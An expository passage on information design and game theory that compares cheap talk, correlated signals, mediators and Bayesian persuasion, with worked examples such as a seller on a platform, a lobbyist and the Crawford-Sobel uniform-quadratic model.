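The types must rank lotteries over actions in the same order, not just the individual actions. Suppose three actions give type 1 payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, and type 2 payoffs of 0, 1 and 3. Both types rank the actions the same way, but only type 2 strictly prefers an even chance of the first or third action to the second action for certain. A mediator can use such differences to make honest reports attractive. In the job interview, where the types disagree even about which position is best, correlated signals gave the applicant her full persuasion value, but talk alone did not.

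## The conditions under which correlation strictly helps

For a sender whose preferences don't depend on the state, correlated signals help exactly when a mediator does. Corrao and Dai give a condition for this, directional improvability. A mediator can typically help if a straight line of receiver beliefs starting at the prior first reaches a belief at which the sender gets more than her cheap-talk payoff and then, farther out, one at which she gets less. The sender gains at the nearer belief, and the farther one deters false reports.

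### A seller on a platform

In a version of Corrao and Dai's main example, a seller offers software on an online platform to three buyers, two general users and one specialist. She knows which kind of user it suits, but the buyers don't. A buyer values the software at 1 if it suits them and 0 otherwise. The price is 1/3, so each buyer buys if they think the software suits them with probability at least 1/3. The buyers all hear the same messages and their decisions don't affect one another, so we can treat them as a single receiver. Let $\mu$ be the probability they assign to the software suiting the specialist. The seller's payoff is the number of sales.

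| Buyers' belief $\mu$ | Who buys | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | The two general users | 2 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | All three | 3 |
| Above 2/3 | The specialist | 1 |

Suppose the prior $p$ is below 1/3. Cheap talk gives the seller 2, because at least one message must leave the belief at or below $p$. With persuasion, a test can move the belief to 1/3 with probability $3p$ and to 0 otherwise, which gives her $2 + 3p$. If the platform applied this test to her report instead, she would always claim that the software suits the specialist.

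To discourage this claim, the platform can sometimes reveal the truth after it, which leaves her with one sale. Let $a$ be the probability of belief 1/3, let $b$ be the probability of belief 1, and let the remaining probability fall on belief 0. The beliefs must average to the prior, and the seller's payoff must have zero covariance with the belief. If we measure payoffs relative to 2, these conditions are

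$$\tfrac13 a + b = p, \qquad a\bigl(\tfrac13 - p\bigr) - b(1-p) = 0.$$

The solution is

$$a = \frac{3p(1-p)}{2(1-2p)}, \qquad b = \frac{p(1-3p)}{2(1-2p)},$$

and the seller's expected payoff is $2 + a - b = 2 + p/(1-2p)$. At a prior of 1/4, the platform uses the following probabilities.

| | Belief 0, two sales | Belief 1/3, three sales | Belief 1, one sale | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
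| Report: suits general users | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Report: suits the specialist | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 |
| Overall | 6/16 | 9/16 | 1/16 | 2.5 |

Both reports give the seller a payoff of 2.5, so the seller has no reason to lie. The payoffs and probabilities are the same as in Salamanca's example, and its two-message correlation device also works here, as long as all three buyers receive the same signal.

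| Prior $p$ | Cheap talk | Correlated signals or a mediator | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 2 | $2 + p/(1-2p)$ | $2 + 3p$ |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Above 2/3 | 1 | 1 | $7 - 6p$ |

Above 2/3, persuasion would help the seller but a mediator can't. She gets 1 from cheap talk, and her payoff is at least 1 at every belief. If a mediator sometimes gave her more than 1, it would do so only at beliefs of 2/3 or less, so her payoff would have a negative covariance with the belief. Reporting that the software suits general users would then lead to extra sales more often, and no outcome would be bad enough to offset this.

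If the platform also sets the price, it can create a bad outcome. Corrao and Dai show that mediation then helps at priors above 2/3 too. Suppose the prior is 3/4 and the seller's payoff is the price times the share of buyers who buy. Without the platform's help, she can get at most 1/3. The platform can instead respond to her reports as follows:

- If she reports that the software suits the specialist, the platform reveals this and charges 1 with probability 3/4. Otherwise it leaves the buyers with a belief of 1/2 and charges 1/2.
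- If she reports that it suits general users, the platform leaves the buyers with a belief of 1/2 and charges 1/2 with probability 3/4. Otherwise it reveals her report and gives the software away.

Both reports give a payoff of 3/8. But the platform now controls an action as well as messages, so Forges's theorem doesn't establish whether correlated signals could replace the platform.

When several players both have private information and act, a mediator can also give them better information in return for truthful reports. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) studies price-setting firms with private knowledge of demand, and gives conditions under which public cheap talk between them conveys nothing but a mediator can still sustain informative communication. The mediator rewards firms that truthfully report low demand with more informative recommendations.

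### Why the nearer belief must be the better one

For any belief $\mu$, let $N(\mu)$ and $\underline{N}(\mu)$ be the highest and lowest payoffs that the sender could get from cheap talk if $\mu$ were the prior. Cheap talk is directionally improvable at $p$ if there are a belief $\mu^-$ and a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 such that

$$\mu^+ = p + \lambda(\mu^- - p) \quad\text{and}\quad N(\mu^+) > N(p) > \underline{N}(\mu^-).$$

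On the platform, if $p$ is below 1/3, we can take $\mu^+ = 1/3$ and $\mu^- = 1$.

Corrao and Dai's third theorem relates this condition to the value of a mediator. One half of the proof constructs a mediator who helps. Write $s$ for $N(p)$, and suppose that some cheap-talk equilibrium at $\mu^+$ pays $s + g$ and some cheap-talk equilibrium at $\mu^-$ pays $s - \ell$, where $g$ and $\ell$ are positive. The mediator reproduces the first with probability $a$ and the second with probability $b$. Otherwise, the mediator reproduces an equilibrium that pays exactly $s$ at a belief $\mu^0$ on the opposite side of the prior. The third equilibrium brings the average belief back to $p$, and it doesn't affect the covariance if we measure payoffs relative to $s$. Honesty therefore requires

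$$a\,g\,(\mu^+ - p) = b\,\ell\,(\mu^- - p), \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad b\,\ell = \lambda\,a\,g.$$

The sender's expected payoff is then

$$s + a g - b \ell = s + (1-\lambda)\,a g,$$

which is more than $s$. A loss far from the prior does more to discourage lying than an equal loss nearby, so the mediator can balance the gain with a smaller expected loss. On the platform at $p = 1/4$, $\lambda$ is 1/9. The outcome with one sale is therefore nine times less likely than the outcome with three, although it costs the seller as much as the other gains her.

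The other half of the proof starts with a mediator who gives the sender more than $s$ and finds such a line. Let $A$ be the expected amount by which her payoff exceeds $s$, counting zero when it doesn't, and let $B$ be the expected amount by which it falls short. Since she gets more than $s$ on average, $A > B$. Now average the beliefs at which she gets more than $s$, weighting each by its probability and the size of the gain, and call the result $\bar\mu^+$. Define $\bar\mu^-$ in the same way for the losses. The zero-covariance condition becomes

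$$A(\bar\mu^+ - p) = B(\bar\mu^- - p).$$

If $B$ were zero, $p$ would equal $\bar\mu^+$, which is an average of beliefs that all yield more than $s$. By Lipnowski and Ravid's argument about making overly attractive messages less informative, cheap talk at $p$ would then yield more than $s$, contradicting the definition of $s$. So $B/A$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, and $\bar\mu^+$ lies between $p$ and $\bar\mu^-$. By the same argument, some cheap-talk equilibrium at $\bar\mu^+$ yields more than $s$ and some cheap-talk equilibrium at $\bar\mu^-$ yields less, so cheap talk is directionally improvable.

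To help the sender, a mediator must also randomise, as Corrao and Dai note in a 2024 version of their paper. If the mediator always answered a given report with the same message, the sender would report honestly only if every message gave her the same payoff, and she could then have sent the messages herself.

The condition fails for the think tank in the previous section. Once the lawmaker is confident enough to pass reform 2, greater confidence never lowers the think tank's payoff. When the lawmaker is less confident than that, the think tank never gets more than it does from cheap talk.

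### For which priors the condition is exact

The construction uses an equilibrium on the opposite side of the prior that still gives the sender $s$. Without such an equilibrium, a mediator may not help even if cheap talk is directionally improvable. For example, suppose the receiver chooses a number $a$ equal to his probability of state 1, and the sender gets $a(1-a)$. The prior probability of state 1 is 1/4, so she gets 3/16 from silence. If the belief moves towards state 1, she gets more at 1/2 and nothing at 1, so cheap talk is directionally improvable. But her payoff is a concave function of the belief, so even persuasion can't improve on silence. The construction fails because she gets less than 3/16 at every belief below 1/4.

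Corrao and Dai therefore add a full-dimensionality condition. It holds at $p$ if, after any small change in the prior, some cheap-talk equilibrium still gives the sender $s$. At such a prior, a mediator helps if and only if cheap talk is directionally improvable. With two states, the condition holds whenever the sender's best cheap-talk payoff is higher than her best payoff from silence.

If the receiver has finitely many actions, full dimensionality holds at almost every prior. The sender's best cheap-talk payoff $N$ then takes only finitely many values, and for each value $w$, the beliefs with $N(\mu) \ge w$ form a convex set. $N$ can change only at the boundary of one of these sets. The boundary of a convex set has zero volume, so almost no prior lies on one. So with finitely many actions, $C(p) > N(p)$ at almost every prior where cheap talk is directionally improvable, and $C(p) = N(p)$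 at every prior where it isn't.

### The best mediator when there are two states

With two states, Corrao and Dai also find the best mediator. We can label the states so that no belief between 0 and $p$ pays the sender more than $N(p)$. If a mediator helps at all, the best one can use just three posteriors $\mu_1 < p < \mu_2 < \mu_3$. The middle one pays more than cheap talk, and $\mu_3$ pays less than $\mu_1$, which pays at most the cheap-talk payoff. Two rules narrow down the choice:

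- Among the beliefs above the prior that pay at least as much as $\mu_2$, none is nearer to the prior.
- Each of the outer beliefs is as far out as it can be, given what it pays.

If the receiver is indifferent between actions, he breaks the tie in the sender's favour at $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and against her at $\mu_3$. On the platform, when the prior is 1/4, any departure from these rules lowers the seller's payoff.

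| Posteriors | Change from the best mediator | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1/3 and 1 | None | 2.5 |
| 0, 1/2 and 1 | Middle belief farther from the prior | 2.2 |
| 0, 1/3 and 2/3 | Upper belief nearer to the prior | 2.43 |
| 1/10, 1/3 and 1 | Lower belief nearer to the prior | 2.4 |

If the receiver has finitely many actions, the three posteriors can be chosen from the end points of the range of beliefs and the cut-offs where his best action changes. The average belief and the zero-covariance condition determine the probabilities for each choice of posteriors and payoffs, so we only need to compare a finite list of candidates.

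With a smooth payoff function, we need calculus. Corrao and Dai's 2024 version has an example of a seller who wants a sale but whose reputation suffers if the product disappoints. Up to a change of scale and a term that her message can't affect, her payoff when the buyer thinks the product is good with probability $\mu$ is

$$200(3\mu^2 - 2\mu^3) - 209\mu.$$

The first term represents sales and the second the harm from high expectations. The payoff is 0 at $\mu = 0$, negative between 0 and 0.55, positive between 0.55 and 0.95, and $-9$ at 1. For priors below 0.55, cheap talk pays 0. The best mediator leads to beliefs of 0, 0.65 and 1. The prior doesn't enter the first-order conditions, so it affects only the probabilities of these beliefs. At a prior of 0.3, this mediator gives the seller 1.08, while persuasion would give her 4.8. Corrao and Dai illustrate the gain with a middle belief of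 3/4, which the best persuasive test would use, but a mediator using it gives her only 0.8 at this prior.

### Lobbying

Corrao and Dai apply the condition to a lobbyist who knows which of $n \ge 3$ policies suits the circumstances. The policymaker can adopt any of them or keep the status quo, which gives him 0. An adopted policy gives him a fixed benefit minus a penalty that depends on how far the policy is from the right one. The penalty for even the smallest mistake is more than twice the benefit, so he adopts a policy only if he thinks it is more likely than not to be the right one. The lobbyist gets $i$ from policy $i$ and 0 from the status quo, whatever the circumstances.

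Let $S_i$ be the set of priors that are averages of beliefs at which the policymaker is willing to adopt policy $i$ or a higher one. The lobbyist's best cheap-talk payoff is the highest $i$ for which the prior is in $S_i$, or 0 if there is none. Except at priors on the boundary of one of these sets, there are three cases:

- If the prior is in $S_n$, the policymaker already adopts the lobbyist's favourite policy, and nothing can improve on silence.
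- If the prior is in $S_{n-1}$ but not in $S_n$, persuasion helps but a mediator doesn't.
- If the prior is not in $S_{n-1}$, a mediator helps, and persuasion helps more.

In the second case, cheap talk gives the think tank a payoff of $n-1$, so only policy $n$ would give it more. A line from the prior that enters the region where the policymaker adopts policy $n$ stays there until it reaches the edge of the set of beliefs, so there is no worse belief farther out to discourage lying. With only two policies, every prior would be in $S_1$, which is why a mediator couldn't help the think tank.

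In the third case, the mediator can use the policymaker's doubt about which of the top two policies is right. If the policymaker thinks the two are equally likely to be right, he keeps the status quo and the lobbyist gets 0. Just short of that belief, on the line from the prior, the lobbyist can still get $n-1$ through cheap talk, because he can tell the policymaker enough to make him willing to adopt one of the two.

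In a three-policy example from the 2024 version, the policymaker gets 1 from the right policy and $-c$ from a wrong one. Take $c = 2$, so that he adopts a policy only if its probability of being right is at least 2/3. Suppose policy 1 is right with probability 0.6 and policies 2 and 3 are right with probability 0.2 each. If nobody talks, he keeps the status quo. Cheap talk pays the lobbyist 1, and persuasion would pay 1.9. The best mediator uses these probabilities:

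| Lobbyist's report | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 is right | 24/29 | 3/29 | 2/29 | 0 |
| Policy 2 is right | 0 | 18/29 | 0 | 11/29 |
| Policy 3 is right | 0 | 0 | 12/29 | 17/29 |

Each report yields a payoff of 36/29, or about 1.24. If the recommendation is policy 2 or 3, the policymaker thinks that policy is right with probability exactly 2/3. If the recommendation is the status quo, he knows policy 1 is wrong but isn't sure enough of either alternative to adopt it.

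To see that no mediator can pay more, let $w$ be the common payoff from each report and $\delta(a \mid k)$ the probability of recommending policy $a$ after report $k$. A report of 2 pays at least $2\delta(2 \mid 2)$ and a report of 3 pays at least $3\delta(3 \mid 3)$, so $\delta(2 \mid 2) \le w/2$ and $\delta(3 \mid 3) \le w/3$. The policymaker's threshold requires $\delta(2 \mid 1) \le \tfrac16\delta(2 \mid 2)$ and $\delta(3 \mid 1) \le \tfrac16\delta(3 \mid 3)$. The payoff from reporting 1 therefore satisfies

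$$w \le 1 + \delta(2 \mid 1) + 2\,\delta(3 \mid 1) \le 1 + \tfrac{w}{12} + \tfrac{w}{9},$$

which gives $w \le 36/29$.

Mediation matters more when mistakes are more harmful. In this example, it helps at almost every prior that gives policy 1 a probability above $1/(1+c)$. These priors make up 44% of all priors if $c = 2$ and 81% if $c = 9$.

### When several expected values matter

For some senders, a mediator always helps if persuasion does. Suppose the sender's payoff depends continuously on at least two quantities that the receiver estimates, such as the expected values of two projects. Suppose it is also strictly quasiconvex, which means that the payoff at any point between two others is strictly below the higher of the payoffs at those two. Corrao and Dai prove that, wherever full dimensionality holds, there are only two possibilities. Either cheap talk gives the sender the highest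 payoff available at any belief, or

$$\text{silence} < \text{cheap talk} < \text{mediation} < \text{persuasion} < \text{highest payoff at any belief}.$$

The proof uses the rounded shape of the region where the sender gets at most her cheap-talk payoff $s$. The prior lies inside this region. Choose two points just outside it, in different directions from the prior, so that their midpoint is still inside. If the receiver's estimates are at this midpoint, silence pays less than $s$. Now move both points slightly towards the prior but keep them outside the region. Their new midpoint is nearer to the prior on the same line, and from there a message can lead to either point, so cheap talk pays more than $s$. This gives the nearer good belief and the farther bad one that the criterion requires. (The seller with two products in the previous section isn't an exception. Her payoff depends on the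 higher of two expected values, which is not strictly quasiconvex.)

Full dimensionality isn't always easy to check, so Corrao and Dai give a condition that guarantees it for a whole region of priors. The sender's payoff must fall at some point as beliefs move from certainty about the state that is worst for her towards certainty about any other state.

One of their examples is an innovator who offers a firm two projects. In the 2024 version, only one project is worth anything: project 1 is worth 1, project 2 is worth 1, or project 2 is worth 2. If the firm accepts, it chooses an effort $e_i$ for each project, at a cost of $e_i^2$, and the project succeeds with probability $e_i$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the projects' expected values, accepting is worth $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/4$ to the firm. Its outside option is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so this is also the probability that it accepts.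 When the firm doesn't know which project is valuable, it divides its effort, which can make the offer less attractive than a known project of low value.

Suppose the three possibilities have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the innovator says nothing, the firm accepts with probability 0.185. Cheap talk raises this to 0.25, and persuasion, which here means full disclosure, raises it to 0.4. The theorem implies that the best mediator achieves an acceptance probability strictly between 0.25 and 0.4.

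### When the receiver gains as well

The firm also gains from the best mediator. Corrao and Dai prove this for acceptance games, in which the sender wants the receiver to accept an offer, and the receiver, who privately knows his outside option, accepts or rejects it. Suppose the logarithm of the outside option's distribution function is concave, as it is for many common distributions. Then whenever the best mediator gives the sender more than cheap talk does, it also gives the receiver a higher expected payoff than any cheap-talk equilibrium.

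When the outside option is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a firm that accepts with probability $z$ has an expected payoff of $(1+z^2)/2$, which is increasing and convex in $z$. In a cheap-talk equilibrium, $z$ is the same after every message and is at most 0.25, so the firm expects at most $17/32$. The mediator raises the average of $z$, which helps the firm, and also makes $z$ vary, which can only help further because the payoff is convex.

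On the platform, whether the buyers gain from mediation depends on the prior and on the cheap-talk equilibrium used for comparison. At a prior of 1/4, their total expected payoff is $11/12$ with the best mediator and $5/6$ if the seller says nothing. In another cheap-talk equilibrium, the buyers' beliefs are 0 and 2/3. At 2/3, the general users are indifferent and each buys with probability 1/2, so the seller still makes two sales on average. The buyers get $23/24$ in this equilibrium, more than with the mediator. Corrao and Dai show that the buyers do better with the mediator than in every cheap-talk equilibrium if the prior is below 1/6.

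The policymaker with three policies may also lose from mediation. With the mediator that is best for the lobbyist, the policymaker's expected payoff is about 0.50, all of it from policy 1. In the cheap-talk equilibria where the lobbyist's payoff is 1, his can be anything from 0 to 0.6. It is 0.6 if the lobbyist always tells him when policy 1 is right and otherwise only hints at which of the other two is right.

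The loss is clearest when cheap talk can reveal the state fully. An example adapted from Corrao and Dai's appendix uses the receiver from Salamanca's example. The receiver's best action changes at beliefs of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The sender gets 0, 1, $-1$ and 0 from the four actions, in order of rising belief, and the prior is 1/8. Full disclosure is an equilibrium because the sender gets 0 in both states. The receiver learns the state and gets 5.

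The best mediator leads to beliefs of 0, 1/4 and 3/4 with probabilities 10/16, 5/16 and 1/16. The sender's payoff rises to 1/4, but she gains only because the receiver is sometimes unsure of the state. His expected payoff falls to

$$\tfrac{10}{16}\cdot 5 + \tfrac{6}{16}\cdot \tfrac{15}{4} \approx 4.53.$$

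## Senders whose preferences depend on the state

When the sender's preferences don't depend on the state, longer talk doesn't help her, so we can measure the value of correlation by comparing her best payoff with a mediator to her best payoff with a single message. This doesn't work when her types have different preferences over the receiver's actions, because longer talk can then raise her best payoff. The indifference condition also becomes one equation per type.

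Comparing a mediator to a single message may therefore overstate the gain from correlation. In the job interview example, the gain would appear to be 2.8 instead of 1.8.

### A payoff that no conversation can reach

Forges's 1985 article on correlated signals also contains an example in which a mediator achieves a payoff that the players can't get in any Nash equilibrium, however long they talk, as Forges recalls in her survey. We can check the same property by hand in a three-state example from Arieli and colleagues. The states are equally likely, and we list the sender's payoff first.

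| | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| State 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| State 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The sender wants the action to match the state. The receiver wants the action to be one step ahead of the state, where 0 follows 2. Without talk, each player's expected payoff is 1/3. Full honesty isn't an equilibrium, because a sender in state 1 would claim that the state is 0 in order to get action 1.

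A mediator can give each player 1/2 by recommending either the action that matches the sender's report or the next action, with equal probability. A truthful sender gets her favourite action half the time. One of the two possible lies gives her the same chance, and the other gives her none. After a recommendation of action 1, the receiver thinks states 0 and 1 are equally likely, so actions 1 and 2 are both optimal for him.

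No mediator can do better for either player. By symmetry, we can consider only rules that treat the three states alike. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of the sender's favourite action and $\beta$ that of the receiver's. Obedience requires $\beta \ge \alpha$, since otherwise the receiver would always move one step beyond the recommendation. Honesty requires $\alpha \ge \beta$, since otherwise the sender would always report one state lower. Both probabilities are therefore at most 1/2. The sender's bound uses only obedience, so 1/2 is also her persuasion value.

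To see why talk can't achieve this, recall that each step of a dimartingale changes either the receiver's belief $\mu$ or the sender's payoff list $x$, but not both. The expected value of a product $\mu^j x^k$ therefore never changes, since each step alters only one factor and leaves that factor's average the same. At the end of any conversation,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_\infty^j\, x_\infty^k\bigr] = p^j x^k \quad \text{for all states } j \text{ and } k.$$

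In this example, let $S = x^0 + x^1 + x^2$ and

$$Q = S - 2\sum_j \mu^j x^{j+1}.$$

At the uniform prior, $Q$ equals $S - \tfrac23 S = S/3$, which is the sender's ex ante payoff. Its expected value stays the same throughout the conversation. At the end, there are two cases:

- All three states are still possible. The list $x$ then gives the probabilities of the three actions, so $S = 1$. The sum in $Q$ is the receiver's expected payoff, which is at least 1/3, so $Q \le 1/3$.
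- The receiver has ruled out at least one state. We can number the states so that state 0 is possible and state 2 isn't. He then never takes action 0, so $x^0 = 0$ and $Q = (\mu^0 - \mu^1)(x^2 - x^1)$. This is never positive. If state 0 is likelier he takes action 1, which makes $x^1$ equal to 1, and if state 1 is likelier he takes action 2, which makes $x^2$ equal to 1.

The sender therefore can't get more than 1/3 from talk, and the receiver doesn't gain either. Type $k$ can imitate any other type $j$, so her payoff is at least the probability of action $k$ in state $j$. These probabilities add up to 1 over the actions, and the sender's payoffs add up to 1 over the types, so each type's payoff must equal the probability of her action in every state. Each action then has the same probability in every state, and the receiver gets 1/3.

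Correlated signals raise both payoffs to 1/2 without a mediator. A device draws a number $s$ from 0, 1 and 2 and shows it to the sender. It shows the receiver either $s$ or $s-1$, with equal probability. The sender adds her number to the state and announces the sum, and the receiver subtracts his number from that sum to find his action. (All arithmetic is modulo 3.) His action is equally likely to be the state or the next number, and neither player knows which.

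### Why two actions are not enough

With only two actions, a mediator can't raise either player's best payoff, so no such example exists. Arieli and colleagues prove the same for any measure of welfare that never falls when both players' payoffs rise.

The result has a short explanation. Call the actions 0 and 1. Every type that prefers action 1 will make whatever report gives it the highest probability, $\bar q$. Every type that prefers action 0 gets action 1 with the lowest available probability, $\underline q$. If these two are equal, the recommendation contains no information. Otherwise, the mediator might as well proceed as follows: recommend action 1 regardless of the report with probability $\underline q$, recommend action 0 regardless with probability $1 - \bar q$, and otherwise pass on the sender's preference. (Types that don't care can say either, at random.)

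The receiver is willing to follow these noisy recommendations, so he would also follow the sender if she honestly told him, in a single message, which action she prefers. Every type would then get her favourite action for certain, and the receiver would do at least as well as before.

But a mediator can still matter to someone else. Arieli and colleagues give this example with two equally likely states.

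| | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| State 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| State 1 | 0, 1/2 | 1, 1 |

The players can get 1 each by talking honestly. Suppose an outsider gets 1 if the receiver takes action 1 in state 0, and nothing otherwise. A mediator can recommend action 1 whenever the sender reports state 1, and half the time when the sender reports state 0. After a recommendation of action 1, the receiver assigns probability 1/3 to state 0 and is indifferent between the actions. The outsider's expected payoff is 1/4, while the players' payoffs fall to 3/4 each.

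Talk can't give the outsider anything. Let $\mu$ be the receiver's belief in state 0 and consider

$$(1 - x^0)\,\max\bigl\{\mu - \tfrac13,\, 0\bigr\}.$$

This function is convex in the belief and in the payoffs separately, so its expected value can't fall during a conversation. It is 0 at the end, because the receiver takes action 0 whenever $\mu$ exceeds 1/3, and type 0 then gets 1. It starts at $(1-x^0)/6$, so $x^0$ must be 1, which means the receiver always takes action 0 in state 0. If the outsider also gets a small amount $\varepsilon$ whatever happens, the mediator multiplies the outsider's payoff by $(\tfrac14 + \varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, which grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

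### Honesty as a set of covariance inequalities

For a sender whose preferences don't depend on the state, honesty means zero covariance between her payoff and the receiver's belief. Corrao and Dai give the general version. Let $x^k$ be type $k$'s payoff after the mediator's recommendation. By Bayes's rule, as before, type $k$ expects $\mathbb{E}[x^k\mu^j/p^j]$ from reporting $j$. She is honest if

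$$\mathrm{Cov}\Bigl(x^k,\ \frac{\mu^k}{p^k} - \frac{\mu^j}{p^j}\Bigr) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } j \ne k.$$

With $n$ states there are $n(n-1)$ such inequalities. Each one requires a type to do better, on average, when the recommendation favours her true state over the alternative. If types $k$ and $j$ have the same payoffs, the inequality for $k$ against $j$ reverses the one for $j$ against $k$, so both covariances must be zero.

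Cheap talk is more restrictive than a mediator. If a single message never rules out a type, each $x^k$ must be constant. In a longer conversation that never rules out a type, $x^k$ can vary, but the product rule above implies that its covariance with every $\mu^j$ is zero. Zero covariance is necessary but not sufficient. A mediator can also use positive covariances, as in the job interview.

Corrao and Dai use the inequalities to show that a mediator can reach the persuasion value when cheap talk doesn't. This can't happen if the sender's preferences don't depend on the state. In their example, the states 0 and 1 are equally likely, and $\mu$ is the receiver's belief in state 1. Type 0 of the sender gets $G(\mu)$ and type 1 gets $G(\mu) - 1/\mu$. The function $G$ is piecewise linear. It rises from 0 at $\mu=0$ to 1 at $\mu=1/4$, falls to 1/2 at $\mu=1/2$, rises to 1 at $\mu=3/4$ and falls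 to 0 at $\mu=1$.

At any positive belief, the sender's average payoff over her two types is

$$(1-\mu)\,G(\mu) + \mu\Bigl(G(\mu) - \frac1\mu\Bigr) = G(\mu) - 1,$$

which is at most 0. A test that leads to beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4 reaches this maximum, so the persuasion value is 0. A mediator can apply the same test to the sender's report. Type 0 gets 1 whatever she reports. Type 1 hates low beliefs, and she expects $-1$ if she is honest and $-7/3$ if she lies. The covariances are 0 for type 0 and 4/3 for type 1, so both satisfy the condition.

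With one cheap-talk message, the sender can get at most $-1/2$, which she also gets from silence or full disclosure. Type 1 would never send a message that induces a belief of 1/4 if she could induce 3/4 instead.

A longer conversation can't reach 0 either. It would have to end at beliefs of 1/4 or 3/4, or at certainty of state 0, where the sender's average payoff is also 0. By the product rule, each type's entry in the payoff list must have the same average in both states. Type 0's entry is always 1 in state 1, so it must always be 1 in state 0 as well, which excludes certainty of state 0. The beliefs 1/4 and 3/4 are then equally likely, and type 1's entry averages $-1$ in state 1 but $-7/3$ in state 0, so no such conversation exists.

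### Computing the mediated payoff with virtual utilities

Finding the best mediator is a linear programme, but Salamanca found a way to turn it into a persuasion problem, which Forges outlines in her survey. The method replaces the sender's payoffs with what Roger Myerson called virtual utilities. These put a price on each temptation to lie. Let $\alpha_{kj} \ge 0$ be the price attached to type $k$'s temptation to claim to be type $j$. The virtual utility of type $k$ from action $a$ is

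$$W^k(a) = U^k(a) + \frac{1}{p^k}\sum_{j \ne k}\bigl[\alpha_{kj}\,U^k(a) - \alpha_{jk}\,U^j(a)\bigr].$$

The virtual utility of an action recommended after a report of type $k$ is lower if another type would lie to get that action. The average virtual utility over a mediator's recommendations equals the sender's true expected payoff plus, for each possible lie, a nonnegative weight times what the sender would lose by telling it. When the mediator's rule makes honesty optimal, these losses are never negative, so the average virtual utility is at least as high as the true expected payoff.

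We can now drop the honesty constraints and calculate the persuasion value with $W$ in place of $U$. For any choice of multipliers, the result is an upper bound on the sender's payoff with a mediator. If there are finitely many states and actions, the lowest of these bounds equals the sender's best mediated payoff, by linear programming duality.

In Salamanca's four-action example, at a prior of 2/5, only type 2 is tempted to lie. The right multiplier on type 2's truth-telling constraint is 0.9, which scales type 1's payoffs by $1 - 0.9/0.4 = -1.25$ and type 2's by $1 + 0.9/0.6 = 2.5$.

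| Virtual utility | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | −2.5 | 0 | −3.75 | −1.25 |
| Type 2 | 5 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

When the belief $\mu$ in state 1 is 0, 1/2 or 1, the highest virtual average is 5, 1.875 or $-1.25$, respectively. These values lie on the line $5 - 6.25\mu$, and the virtual average is below this line at every other belief. The line is therefore the concave envelope, and at the prior it equals 2.5, the mediated payoff found earlier. The best mediator induces the same three beliefs. With a price of 0, the problem would be ordinary persuasion and the bound would be 2.8.

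Type 1's virtual utilities are negative because anything that makes her report more attractive also encourages type 2 to lie. The same formula applies when the types have different payoffs, but it includes the prior, and the best multipliers usually depend on the prior too, so a single graph no longer gives the answer for every prior. With infinitely many actions, the bounds may approach the mediated payoff without reaching it. In an example by Corrao and Dai with two equally likely states, 0 and 1, a mediator can give the sender at most 1/4. If the multiplier on type 0's truth-telling constraint is $\alpha \ge \tfrac14$ and the other multiplier is 0, the bound is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac{1}{8\alpha}$, which approaches 1/4 as $\alpha$ grows but never reaches it.

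### The uniform-quadratic model

The best-studied sender with state-dependent preferences comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 article on cheap talk. The state $\theta$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The receiver wants his action to equal $\theta$, while the sender wants it to equal $\theta + b$, where $b > 0$ is her bias. Each player's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the player's own ideal. For example, the sender could be a regional manager who always wants slightly more capacity than headquarters does.

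The receiver's best action is his posterior mean, so his expected loss is the variance that remains after communication. The sender's ex ante loss is the same variance plus $b^2$, so both players rank all equilibria the same way.

With one message, the sender can only say which of several intervals contains the state. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out the formulas. A sender at the border between two intervals must be indifferent between the two resulting actions, which makes each interval longer than the one below it by $4b$. An equilibrium with $j$ intervals therefore exists only if $b < 1/(2j(j-1))$, and it leaves a variance of

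$$\frac{1}{12j^2} + \frac{(j^2-1)\,b^2}{3}.$$

If the bias is 1/4 or more, a single message conveys nothing. At a bias of 1/5, the sender can say whether the state is above or below 0.1, and the receiver takes action 0.55 if it is above and 0.05 if it is below. The remaining variance is 0.0608, compared with $1/12$, or 0.0833, without communication.

### How much a mediator can improve on this

One equation covers silence, talk and mediation alike. Let $L$ be the remaining variance and $\ell$ the expected loss of the lowest type, $\theta = 0$. Write $u(\theta)$ for the expected payoff of type $\theta$. No type gains by imitating a neighbour, which implies $u'(\theta) = 2(\mathbb{E}[a \mid \theta] - \theta - b)$. If we integrate this, average over the types and use the fact that the receiver's action is his posterior mean, we find that the average of $u$ is $-\ell + 2L - b$. It is also $-L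 - b^2$, so

$$L = \frac{b(1-b) + \ell}{3}.$$

The variance is therefore at least $b(1-b)/3$, and it equals this bound only if the lowest type always gets her ideal action, $b$. Maria Goltsman, Johannes Hörner, Gregory Pavlov and Francesco Squintani showed in 2009 that a mediator can reach the bound whenever the bias is below 1/2. When the bias is 1/2 or more, even a mediator can't convey anything useful.

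At a bias of 1/5, the following mediator is optimal. The sender reports whether the state is below 0.2. If it is, the mediator recommends action 0.2. If not, the mediator recommends 0.6 with probability 15/16 and 0.2 with probability 1/16. A sender at the border has an ideal action of 0.4, halfway between the two, so she is indifferent, and every other type strictly prefers to be honest. After a recommendation of 0.6, the state is uniform between 0.2 and 1, with a mean of 0.6. After a recommendation of 0.2, the posterior mean is

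$$\frac{0.2 \cdot 0.1 + 0.05 \cdot 0.6}{0.25} = 0.2.$$

The receiver therefore follows both recommendations. The remaining variance is $0.16/3$, or 0.0533.

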